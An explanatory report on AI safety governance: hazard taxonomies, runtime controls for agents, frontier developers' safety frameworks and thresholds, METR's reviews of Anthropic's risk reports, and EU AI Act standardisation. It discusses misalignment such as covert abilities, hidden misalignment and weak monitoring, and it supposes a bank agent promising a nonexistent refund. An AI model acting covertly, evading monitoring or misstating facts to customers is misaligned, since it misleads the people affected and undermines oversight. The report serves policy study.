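### Shared categories and local rules

The main argument for a shared list of hazards is that it lets people compare results and reuse each other's work. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) builds a filter on AILuminate's 12 categories for this reason. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic models, also uses these categories, but notes that the field lacks full consensus and that several organisations still use their own definitions.

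Some of those differences reflect real disagreements. AILuminate's prompts and rules are in American English and follow US cultural norms, and MLCommons did not hold a public comment period. The benchmark's policy is the same everywhere. A uniform policy seems reasonable for child sexual exploitation, but defamation, hate and electoral advice depend much more on local law and history. A single rule could permit a reply that is illegal in one country and forbid ordinary political speech in another.

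Translating prompts is not enough to cover local forms of abuse. MLCommons' main suppliers could use machine translation for Hindi prompts but had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking Indian culture, so MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. The category names stayed the same, but the examples came from people who knew the local forms of abuse. This approach is slower and more expensive, but it is probably the only way to find abuse that outsiders would not recognise.

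Industries also have their own requirements, as Gehrmann and colleagues found in finance. For example, AILuminate would not detect the bank's false refund, because annotators following its guidance look for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. An agent that promised a nonexistent refund could pass if it also suggested consulting a professional.

The 12 categories work better as a minimum. Ghosh and colleagues intend the physical and nonphysical groups as a baseline and expect some developers to be stricter. Users of the standard can switch off the contextual categories where they do not apply, so an adult fiction service could allow sexual content that a children's tutor would block. Buyers may mistakenly treat the minimum as sufficient, because a "Very Good" rating sounds like a judgement on the whole product even though it covers only the listed hazards.

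The latest version of the rules makes local variation easier. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), released in October, uses version 1.4 of the AILuminate standard. Annotators give each reply two scores, one for how far it legitimises harm and one for how far it enables harm. A separate document sets out which scores count as violations. Two regulators could therefore share the scores but count different ones as violations. They would still need to agree on what the scores mean, which is easier than agreeing on what to ban. The benchmark doesn't cover specialised advice, the category closest to the bank's problem.

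### Why a management standard cannot become a filter

MLCommons also wants to connect its tests to the standards companies use to manage AI. In February 2026 it announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, to close the gap between high-level standards and technical performance (MLCommons, 2026).

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* argues that nobody can turn such standards directly into rules for software to enforce. The standards describe responsibilities and processes, but do not define which actions an agent can take or under what conditions. An organisation could therefore follow a standard fully and still have no working control on its agent. Some requirements, such as fairness, also need human judgement. A filter is also a poor remedy for bad design. Checking an agent's messages will not make it safe if it has access to every system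 in a company.

The paper proposes translating each requirement in five steps. The organisation first states the objective. It then rewrites it as a specific control: who acts, what they do, what it affects, under what condition, what the software decides, what record it keeps and who is responsible. Next it asks whether software can enforce the control while the system runs. This works best when the software can see the relevant facts before the action, the rule is clear, and the harm would be hard to undo. The organisation then assigns the control to one or more of four layers:

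- governance, which sets the aims, owners and exceptions
- design, which limits what the agent can reach
- runtime, which checks actions as they happen
- assurance, which covers logs, audits and reviews

The last step is to confirm the record and the person responsible.

The paper's example is an agent that buys supplies for a company.

| Requirement | Can software enforce it at runtime? | Where it belongs |
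|---|---|---|
| Order only from approved suppliers | Yes | Design and runtime: a restricted supplier list, checked before each order |
| Get human approval above €5,000 | Yes | Runtime: the order waits for approval |
| Use only the systems needed for purchasing | Mostly | Design and runtime: limited access rights, checked on use |
| Rank suppliers fairly and explain the ranking | Hardly | Design, audits and human review |
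| Make every change traceable | Mostly | Runtime logging and later review |

Forcing a fairness requirement into a rule that software can check would lose part of its aim. The company could make the agent compare at least three quotes, which is easy to check, but the agent could still favour large suppliers every time. The paper calls this a problem of policy fidelity, meaning that the control no longer preserves the original aim.

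The method is sensible but largely untested. The paper applies it to one invented company and relies on public summaries of the international standards. Two teams could also disagree about whether a rule is clear enough for software, and the scoring guide has only broad descriptions to help them decide. The method's main benefit may be that it requires someone to write down which layer is responsible.

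If a bank's AI agent pays refunds through a software tool, the bank can enforce a runtime rule that blocks any payment without an approved claim. A sentence promising a refund is harder to control, because a classifier must first recognise the promise, and classifiers make errors. The bank could avoid much of that problem by designing the agent to take any statement about refunds word for word from the bank's published terms.

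## Safety thresholds in AI companies' own policies

Besides filters that check individual messages, the largest AI developers have rules for deciding whether to release a model, and sometimes whether to keep training it. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and reducing severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The frameworks would not prevent less severe errors, such as a bank's AI agent inventing a refund.

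### From a named risk to a release decision

For biological weapons, a developer would go through roughly these steps:

1. Describe how the harm could happen. For example, a science graduate with no experience of weapons might use a chatbot as a laboratory adviser.
2. Set a threshold: how much help, to whom, would be too much?
3. Test the model. The developer might have it answer experts' questions, or run an uplift trial, which compares novices who have the model with novices who don't.
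4. Match safeguards to the result. These could include filters, access limited to vetted users, and better protection for the model's weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to copy it.
5. Decide whether to release the model, delay it or stop developing it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal safety threshold that pairs a measurement of the risk with a measurement of the safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that if novices using the model complete 20% of the dangerous tasks in a trial, the model's filters must stop 99% of expert attempts to get round them. If the filters stopped only 95%, the developer would not release the model. The developer would derive both numbers from a stated limit on acceptable risk and add a safety margin.

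AI companies' frameworks rarely set exact thresholds. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, calls for "a strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

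METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded to work on safety research, standards and evaluations, analysed the frameworks' common elements in 2024. Such work gives companies a shared outline, but each company still writes its own definitions.

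### One risk, three thresholds

The table compares three developers' thresholds for help with known biological weapons. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording was current in December 2025, and Anthropic's is from July 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
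| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| With what | Making or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Reference scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats |
| Compared with | Not stated | The tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

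Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds in the first row are fairly comparable, since both refer to someone with basic technical training. Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources, so it could classify a poor expert or a rich amateur differently than the other two companies would.

Suppose a model helps a biology graduate produce a known pathogen but gives no useful help with releasing it. The model would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires only help with creating the pathogen, but it might not cross Anthropic's, which also requires help with deploying it. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how much harm the help adds. If the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%, expected deaths rise from 100 to 200 a year. Google DeepMind's threshold does not specify whether another 100 expected deaths a year count as harm "at severe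 scale".

The comparison in the last row can matter just as much. In a hypothetical uplift trial, 5% of novices succeed with 2021 tools, 10% with the best models of 2023 and 20% with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate relative to the 2021 baseline but only doubles it relative to the 2023 one. Anthropic uses 2023 models as the baseline for its higher threshold, on novel weapons. If a company instead compared each new model with models its rivals had already released, it could approve a long series of small increases without ever recording a large one.

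Microsoft and OpenAI also define the levels "High" and "Critical" differently. A model can reach Microsoft's "High" level by helping a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a science education, to develop a known weapon. OpenAI would call much the same person a "novice". Microsoft's "Critical" level covers models that significantly lower the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI's involves highly dangerous novel threats, or a model that can complete the engineering of a threat without human help. If a regulator asked both companies to report every model at "High", the reports would cover models that met different thresholds.

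### What the frameworks have in common

METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability, such as internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
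| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The last row affects the rest because a model tested with clumsy questions or poor tools can score below a threshold that it would cross if a determined attacker used it. Five of the 12 companies did not address this problem. The counts describe policies at one point in time, and some of the conditions for halting have since become weaker.

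Stelling and colleagues scored the same 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and suggestions for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

| Dimension | Median | Best score on each criterion, combined |
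|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows how a company would score if it matched the best-scoring company on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% for its thresholds and 10% for its audits, and another scores the reverse. Both average 45%, but a company that copied the first's thresholds and the second's audits would average 80%. Across all 65 criteria, the combined score is 51%, almost three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use. The gap is smallest for risk analysis, where even the best practices are weak.

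Companies scored low partly because Stelling and colleagues compared a new field with industries that have had decades of practice. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Their findings about wording are more useful than the total scores. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, so an outsider could not easily predict what the company would do or show that it had broken a commitment.

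Quantitative thresholds need a procedure for acting on them. xAI's framework relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company has no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment.

For that index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. For safety frameworks specifically, the grades were:

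- Anthropic B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C and Meta C-
- xAI D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-
- DeepSeek and Mistral F

The institute divides this topic into the same four dimensions as Stelling and colleagues, and both rank Anthropic first. But a reader might take 34% as a failure and B- as a respectable pass. The two assessments have no common scale, and the experts chose their own weights and looked at newer policies, so nobody can convert one result into the other.

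### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

All 12 companies planned to update their frameworks, which is sensible because the technology changes quickly. Updating also allows a company to move a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's policy is the oldest and has a public changelog, so its changes are the easiest to follow.

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Sets "AI Safety Levels", each with required safeguards, and promises a pause if the safeguards are not ready |
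| October 2024 | 2.0 | Adds a threshold for AI research, replaces fixed tests with a broader case that a model is far from the thresholds, and makes the ability to replicate autonomously a reason for more testing, not an automatic trigger |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third security level must stop |
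| February 2026 | 3.0 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | Revises the AI research threshold twice and the novel weapons threshold once, and gives an independent trust more say over outside reviews |

The February rewrite was the most important. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the original promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the first version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

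Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, for each threshold, the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do and those it thinks every frontier developer should adopt. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard if other developers do not. If AI can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical development work, and produce regular reports with outside review.

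Anthropic cites a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic also found detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid, because it could not predict which tests and protections would suit models that did not yet exist.

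The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Stelling and colleagues had already warned that if companies measure their risk relative to competitors, they could lower their standards together.

Anthropic's argument about unilateral pauses is plausible, but it depends on a forecast of what rivals would do, and the company conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". The new policy still requires a delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses its AI research threshold, it must delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them before going ahead.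 In other circumstances, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. These include the case where rivals are close behind and at least one is careless, which is probably the most dangerous.

Both sides see a need for outside enforcement. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. The two sides disagree about what a company owes the public until such a body exists. An advantage of the old promise was that an outsider could check it without knowing anything about the company's competitors.

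In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that can replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, and the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new threshold covers smaller disasters but requires a more capable model, so it is unclear which version is stricter without testing the same model under both.

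A supplier contract that cites a safety framework should name the version, as with Australia's guardrails, because Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The contract should also name the document, because Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which have no threshold of their own in the voluntary policy.

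### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic added its AI research threshold in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since. The concern is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. Other dangerous abilities could then arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further.

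Here, the rate of progress doubles if the company makes two normal years' worth of improvement in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold improvement. Two normal years would bring a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement, so the company would have to achieve 81-fold in one year, rather than 18-fold, to double the rate.

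Anthropic compares its progress with the rate it would expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. In July it added that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup of more than two times was plausible.

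METR then spent 11 weeks examining the question, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, about 15 interviews and access to internal data. Its best guess in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa give the figures behind the debate.

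| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index, since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same kind of analysis with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The threshold of exactly twice the normal rate falls in the middle of this uncertainty, so careful people could have argued from observation alone that it had or had not been met. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate is 1.9 times normal, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI by itself would account for a rate of about 1.7. Under a stricter definition, which required AI alone to double the pace, the threshold would more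 clearly not have been met yet. Anthropic's definition requires only that AI be a substantial part of the cause.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out some of this, summarising the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's evidence mostly concerned tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

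On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It also found that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two".

Anthropic's position changed within days. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November and part of its preparation to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Yet in the documentation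 for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner notes that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The threshold's wording made this possible. In February, Anthropic's threshold concerned whether a model could compress two years of past progress into one. By July, it concerned the company's current or expected rate of progress.

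Counting expected doublings is useful because a warning that comes only after progress has doubled may be too late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and the policy sets no date by which the expected doubling must happen. The company that makes the forecast also holds most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since the threshold is about faster AI progress, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

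The practical consequences of meeting the AI research threshold are less clear than they should be. Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead also depends on having such a model or being about to develop one. If the company has met the threshold but its latest released model has not, Anthropic could argue that the review duty has not begun. A critic could reply that the point of acting on expectations is to start early.

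### What "low" risk rested on

The August report also covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claims supporting this conclusion: models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, hidden and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

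Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

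This was a fairly light review of a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in May, in its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research. Anthropic had called the risk "very low", partly because of a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests.

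Two companies could both describe their risk as "low" when one has dangerous models with tested safeguards and the other only has weak models. Under its policy, Anthropic accepts weak capabilities as an argument for low risk at first, but expects that argument to become insufficient as models improve. If Anthropic is right about how quickly that will happen, it will need evidence about its safeguards in about half the time its past rate of progress would suggest.

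## The ISO vocabulary and the EU AI Act

Anthropic could issue five versions of its policy in under five months because it needed nobody else's consent. Many countries must agree on a formal standard, so it changes slowly, but everyone who uses it works from the same text. ISO writes its AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In the EU, some standards also have legal effects, because under the AI Act of 2024 a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

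### How a word enters the vocabulary

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which can join committees on subjects that interest them. The AI committee, SC 42, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). The committee published its vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and has been adding generative AI terms through an amendment.

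A new term passes through roughly six stages:

1. Members vote on whether to start the project.
2. A working group of experts writes a working draft.
3. The full committee comments on a committee draft, sometimes more than once.
4. National bodies vote on a complete draft for 12 weeks. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
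5. The experts deal with the comments. If they change the substance, a final vote follows.
6. ISO and the IEC publish the text.

A draft must meet both voting conditions. If 30 participating members vote and 21 approve, the draft has 70% support but still fails, because the nine votes against are 30% of the total and exceed the limit. A company that wants a particular definition therefore has to persuade several national committees, or at least avoid provoking too many votes against it.

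Work on the generative AI amendment began on 24 May 2024, according to the project page for DIN's *Information technology* (2025). National bodies voted on the draft from 25 August to 17 November 2025. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) gives 17 March 2027 as the European publication date, so adding the 17 new entries would take 34 months. DIN also lists a second amendment, begun on 26 October 2025, three weeks before voting on the first closed. Its public entry lists a committee but no terms.

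The draft amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks "in one or more domains". The AI Act's nearest term, "general-purpose AI model", requires significant generality. A model that interprets every kind of medical scan and does nothing else would probably be a foundation model under the ISO draft but might not be a general-purpose model under the Act.

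The draft defines a prompt as an input that gives a generative AI system overarching instructions on how to process the input. The bank's standing instruction to its agent, to discuss only the bank's own products, clearly fits. A customer's question about overdraft fees fits less well because it contains no overarching instructions. Yet most people would call it a prompt too, and another part of the draft mentions a "user prompt". The US Treasury found that financial firms disagreed about the word, and the new definition might not settle their disagreement.

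The draft has no entry for "guardrail" or "safeguard", but a passage on alignment describes safety alignment as the part of alignment that puts safeguards into an AI system "and its use". Under that wording, the developer's refusal training and the bank's staff review of disputed payments could equally count as safeguards. The draft doesn't specify how well either must work.

National bodies approved the amendment with comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Editors can therefore still change the wording before publication. A definition of "guardrail" seems unlikely now, since members have already voted on the list of terms.

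### From a legal duty to a test

A vocabulary fixes what words mean. The EU also uses standards to fix what companies must do. Since 1985, its product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act, the process works like this:

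1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts.
3. People and organisations in the member countries can comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
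5. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the corresponding part of the law.

Under the European Commission's draft request, the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". For example, a company that follows a standard on record-keeping is not presumed to meet the accuracy requirement.

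The accuracy requirement shows how much a standard has to add to the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppose the bank buys an AI system to decide which customers can have a loan, a form of credit assessment that the Act treats as high-risk. Before anyone can test the system against Article 15, somebody has to answer at least six questions.

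| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| What is an error? | The bank sees when a borrower fails to repay, but it never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid |
| Whose applications go into the test? | The system might do well with salaried staff and badly with the self-employed |
| How many applications? | If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, the measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4% |
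| What is the limit? | With a limit of 6%, the system passes if only the measured rate counts, and fails if the whole range must be below the limit |
| Does each group count separately? | An error rate of 4% for nine-tenths of applicants and 14% for the rest also averages 5% |
| When must the bank repeat the test? | A system trained in good economic times may get worse in a recession |

Some of these problems have technical solutions, although testing can't determine what the limit should be. If the bank tested 4,000 applications and again found 5% wrong, the plausible range would shrink to between 4.3% and 5.7%, and the system would pass at either end of that range. The bank could also learn about refused applicants by approving a small random sample of them and seeing who repays, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

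The Commission assesses standards with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Several JTC 21 projects should help. The planned standards on language and computer vision define ways to evaluate a system's results and give guidance on choosing among them. Their published scopes cover how to measure quality but do not mention a required score. A single score for all systems would make little sense, since an error rate that is tolerable in sorting loan enquiries could be dangerous in reading X-rays. But a provider (the Act's word for a developer) that picks its own score is in the same position as Australian companies were under guardrail 4.

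### Two meanings of risk

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the Act, found in May 2024 that the standard and the Act were not fully aligned. The Commission later ruled the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

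ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which organisations usually read as uncertainty about their own objectives. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Suppose the loan system wrongly refuses 200 creditworthy people a year, all from a small minority. The bank loses a little interest, so it could record a minor risk to its business. Under the Act, the risk is the harm to those 200 people. The ISO standard narrows this gap by also requiring organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, though it still starts from the organisation's aims.

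JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. The contents page of the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows separate lists of terms for management systems and for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC also circulated ISO/IEC 42001 for adoption as a European standard. This could confuse buyers, because a supplier can truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that gives no presumption of compliance with Article 17.

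CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for organisations in any sector and one part of a larger set, so the bank's supplier could follow all of it and still not know which error rate is acceptable for loans.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and expected them by August 2025. The first standard appeared in July 2026. Smith gives three main reasons for the delay.

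The first is the amount of work, which was large for organisations with limited resources and a tight timetable. Consensus also took longer than expected. JTC 21 is unusually big and diverse, and about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in November 2025. Its members were then still working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft on risk management, which would take 100 hours of meetings at 15 minutes per request.

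The third reason is probably the hardest to fix. The Commission had asked for standards in areas with no settled state of the art, and some of the Act's requirements had no equivalent in any international standard. Standards committees usually write down what competent engineers already do, but engineers had not yet agreed on how to measure an AI system's effect on fundamental rights.

ETUC reported that Commission officials put much of the blame on a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission's February 2025 review of the drafts had found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. JTC 21 also had to rewrite its cybersecurity draft extensively after the Commission listed what was missing. The committee has a group that looks for inconsistent terms across its projects, so even one committee working under one law cannot assume that its terms are consistent.

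Standards for simpler products have had similar delays. Smith notes that the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade. Without harmonised cybersecurity standards, nearly all radio equipment manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until 2025, when they became able to assess their own products.

### The omnibus moves the deadlines

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the Act's high-risk duties start only once standards and other support were available. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. Their amending law, the AI Omnibus, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first high-risk duties would have begun, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

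| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit, hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates are easier to plan for. They also prevent companies from gaining time by prolonging the argument in JTC 21, which the first proposal would have allowed. But the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

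The next table combines dates from the policy database Digital Policy Alert with the position in July 2026 as described in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

| Standard | Progress |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Adopted 12 July 2026, in the Official Journal since 14 October |
| Risk management | Public enquiry until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | Public enquiry until 30 July |
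| Logging | Public enquiry until 20 August |
| Computer vision | Enquiry finished, comments under review |
| Bias | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | With the Commission, enquiry expected in September |

EN 18286 took almost nine months to go from the end of its public enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would reach the Journal in April 2027. The standard on bias would follow around September 2027 if its enquiry opened on time and lasted the usual 12 weeks. The bank's supplier would then have about three months to test its loan system, correct it and document the results. A second round of voting could use up those three months.

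As a fallback, the European Commission can publish guidance or write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. In February 2026 it was not planning any common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Companies can also demonstrate compliance without a standard, though Smith expects that to be more complex and expensive.

### Who should decide questions of rights?

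In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about a lack of transparency in how the EU makes its AI standards. It pointed to a 2016 ruling by the EU's highest court, James Elliott Construction, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that people should therefore be able to see who writes them. JTC 21's participants are barred from revealing one another's affiliations without consent, and consultants need not name their clients. The group also believes that large technology companies dominate the work.

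Most standards barely raise this problem. A committee that decides how strong a ladder must be makes a judgement about safety, but it doesn't have to consider equal treatment. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* observed that the AI standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights.

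The loan system, for example, has an error rate of 4% for most applicants and 14% for a minority. If a standard permits a gap of ten percentage points, the standards body has decided how much unequal treatment the law will tolerate. If the standard sets no maximum, the provider decides. The planned standard on bias covers bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system, which seems to give the companies some say in which bias counts. EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, an opinion from an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, would exclude workers' rights and working conditions from standards.

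In its reply, the European Commission argued that turning law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the results. It also described several checks:

- Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work, as observers without a vote.
- Any stakeholder can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.
- No standard has legal effect until the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal.
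- The European Parliament and national governments can object to a standard even after that.

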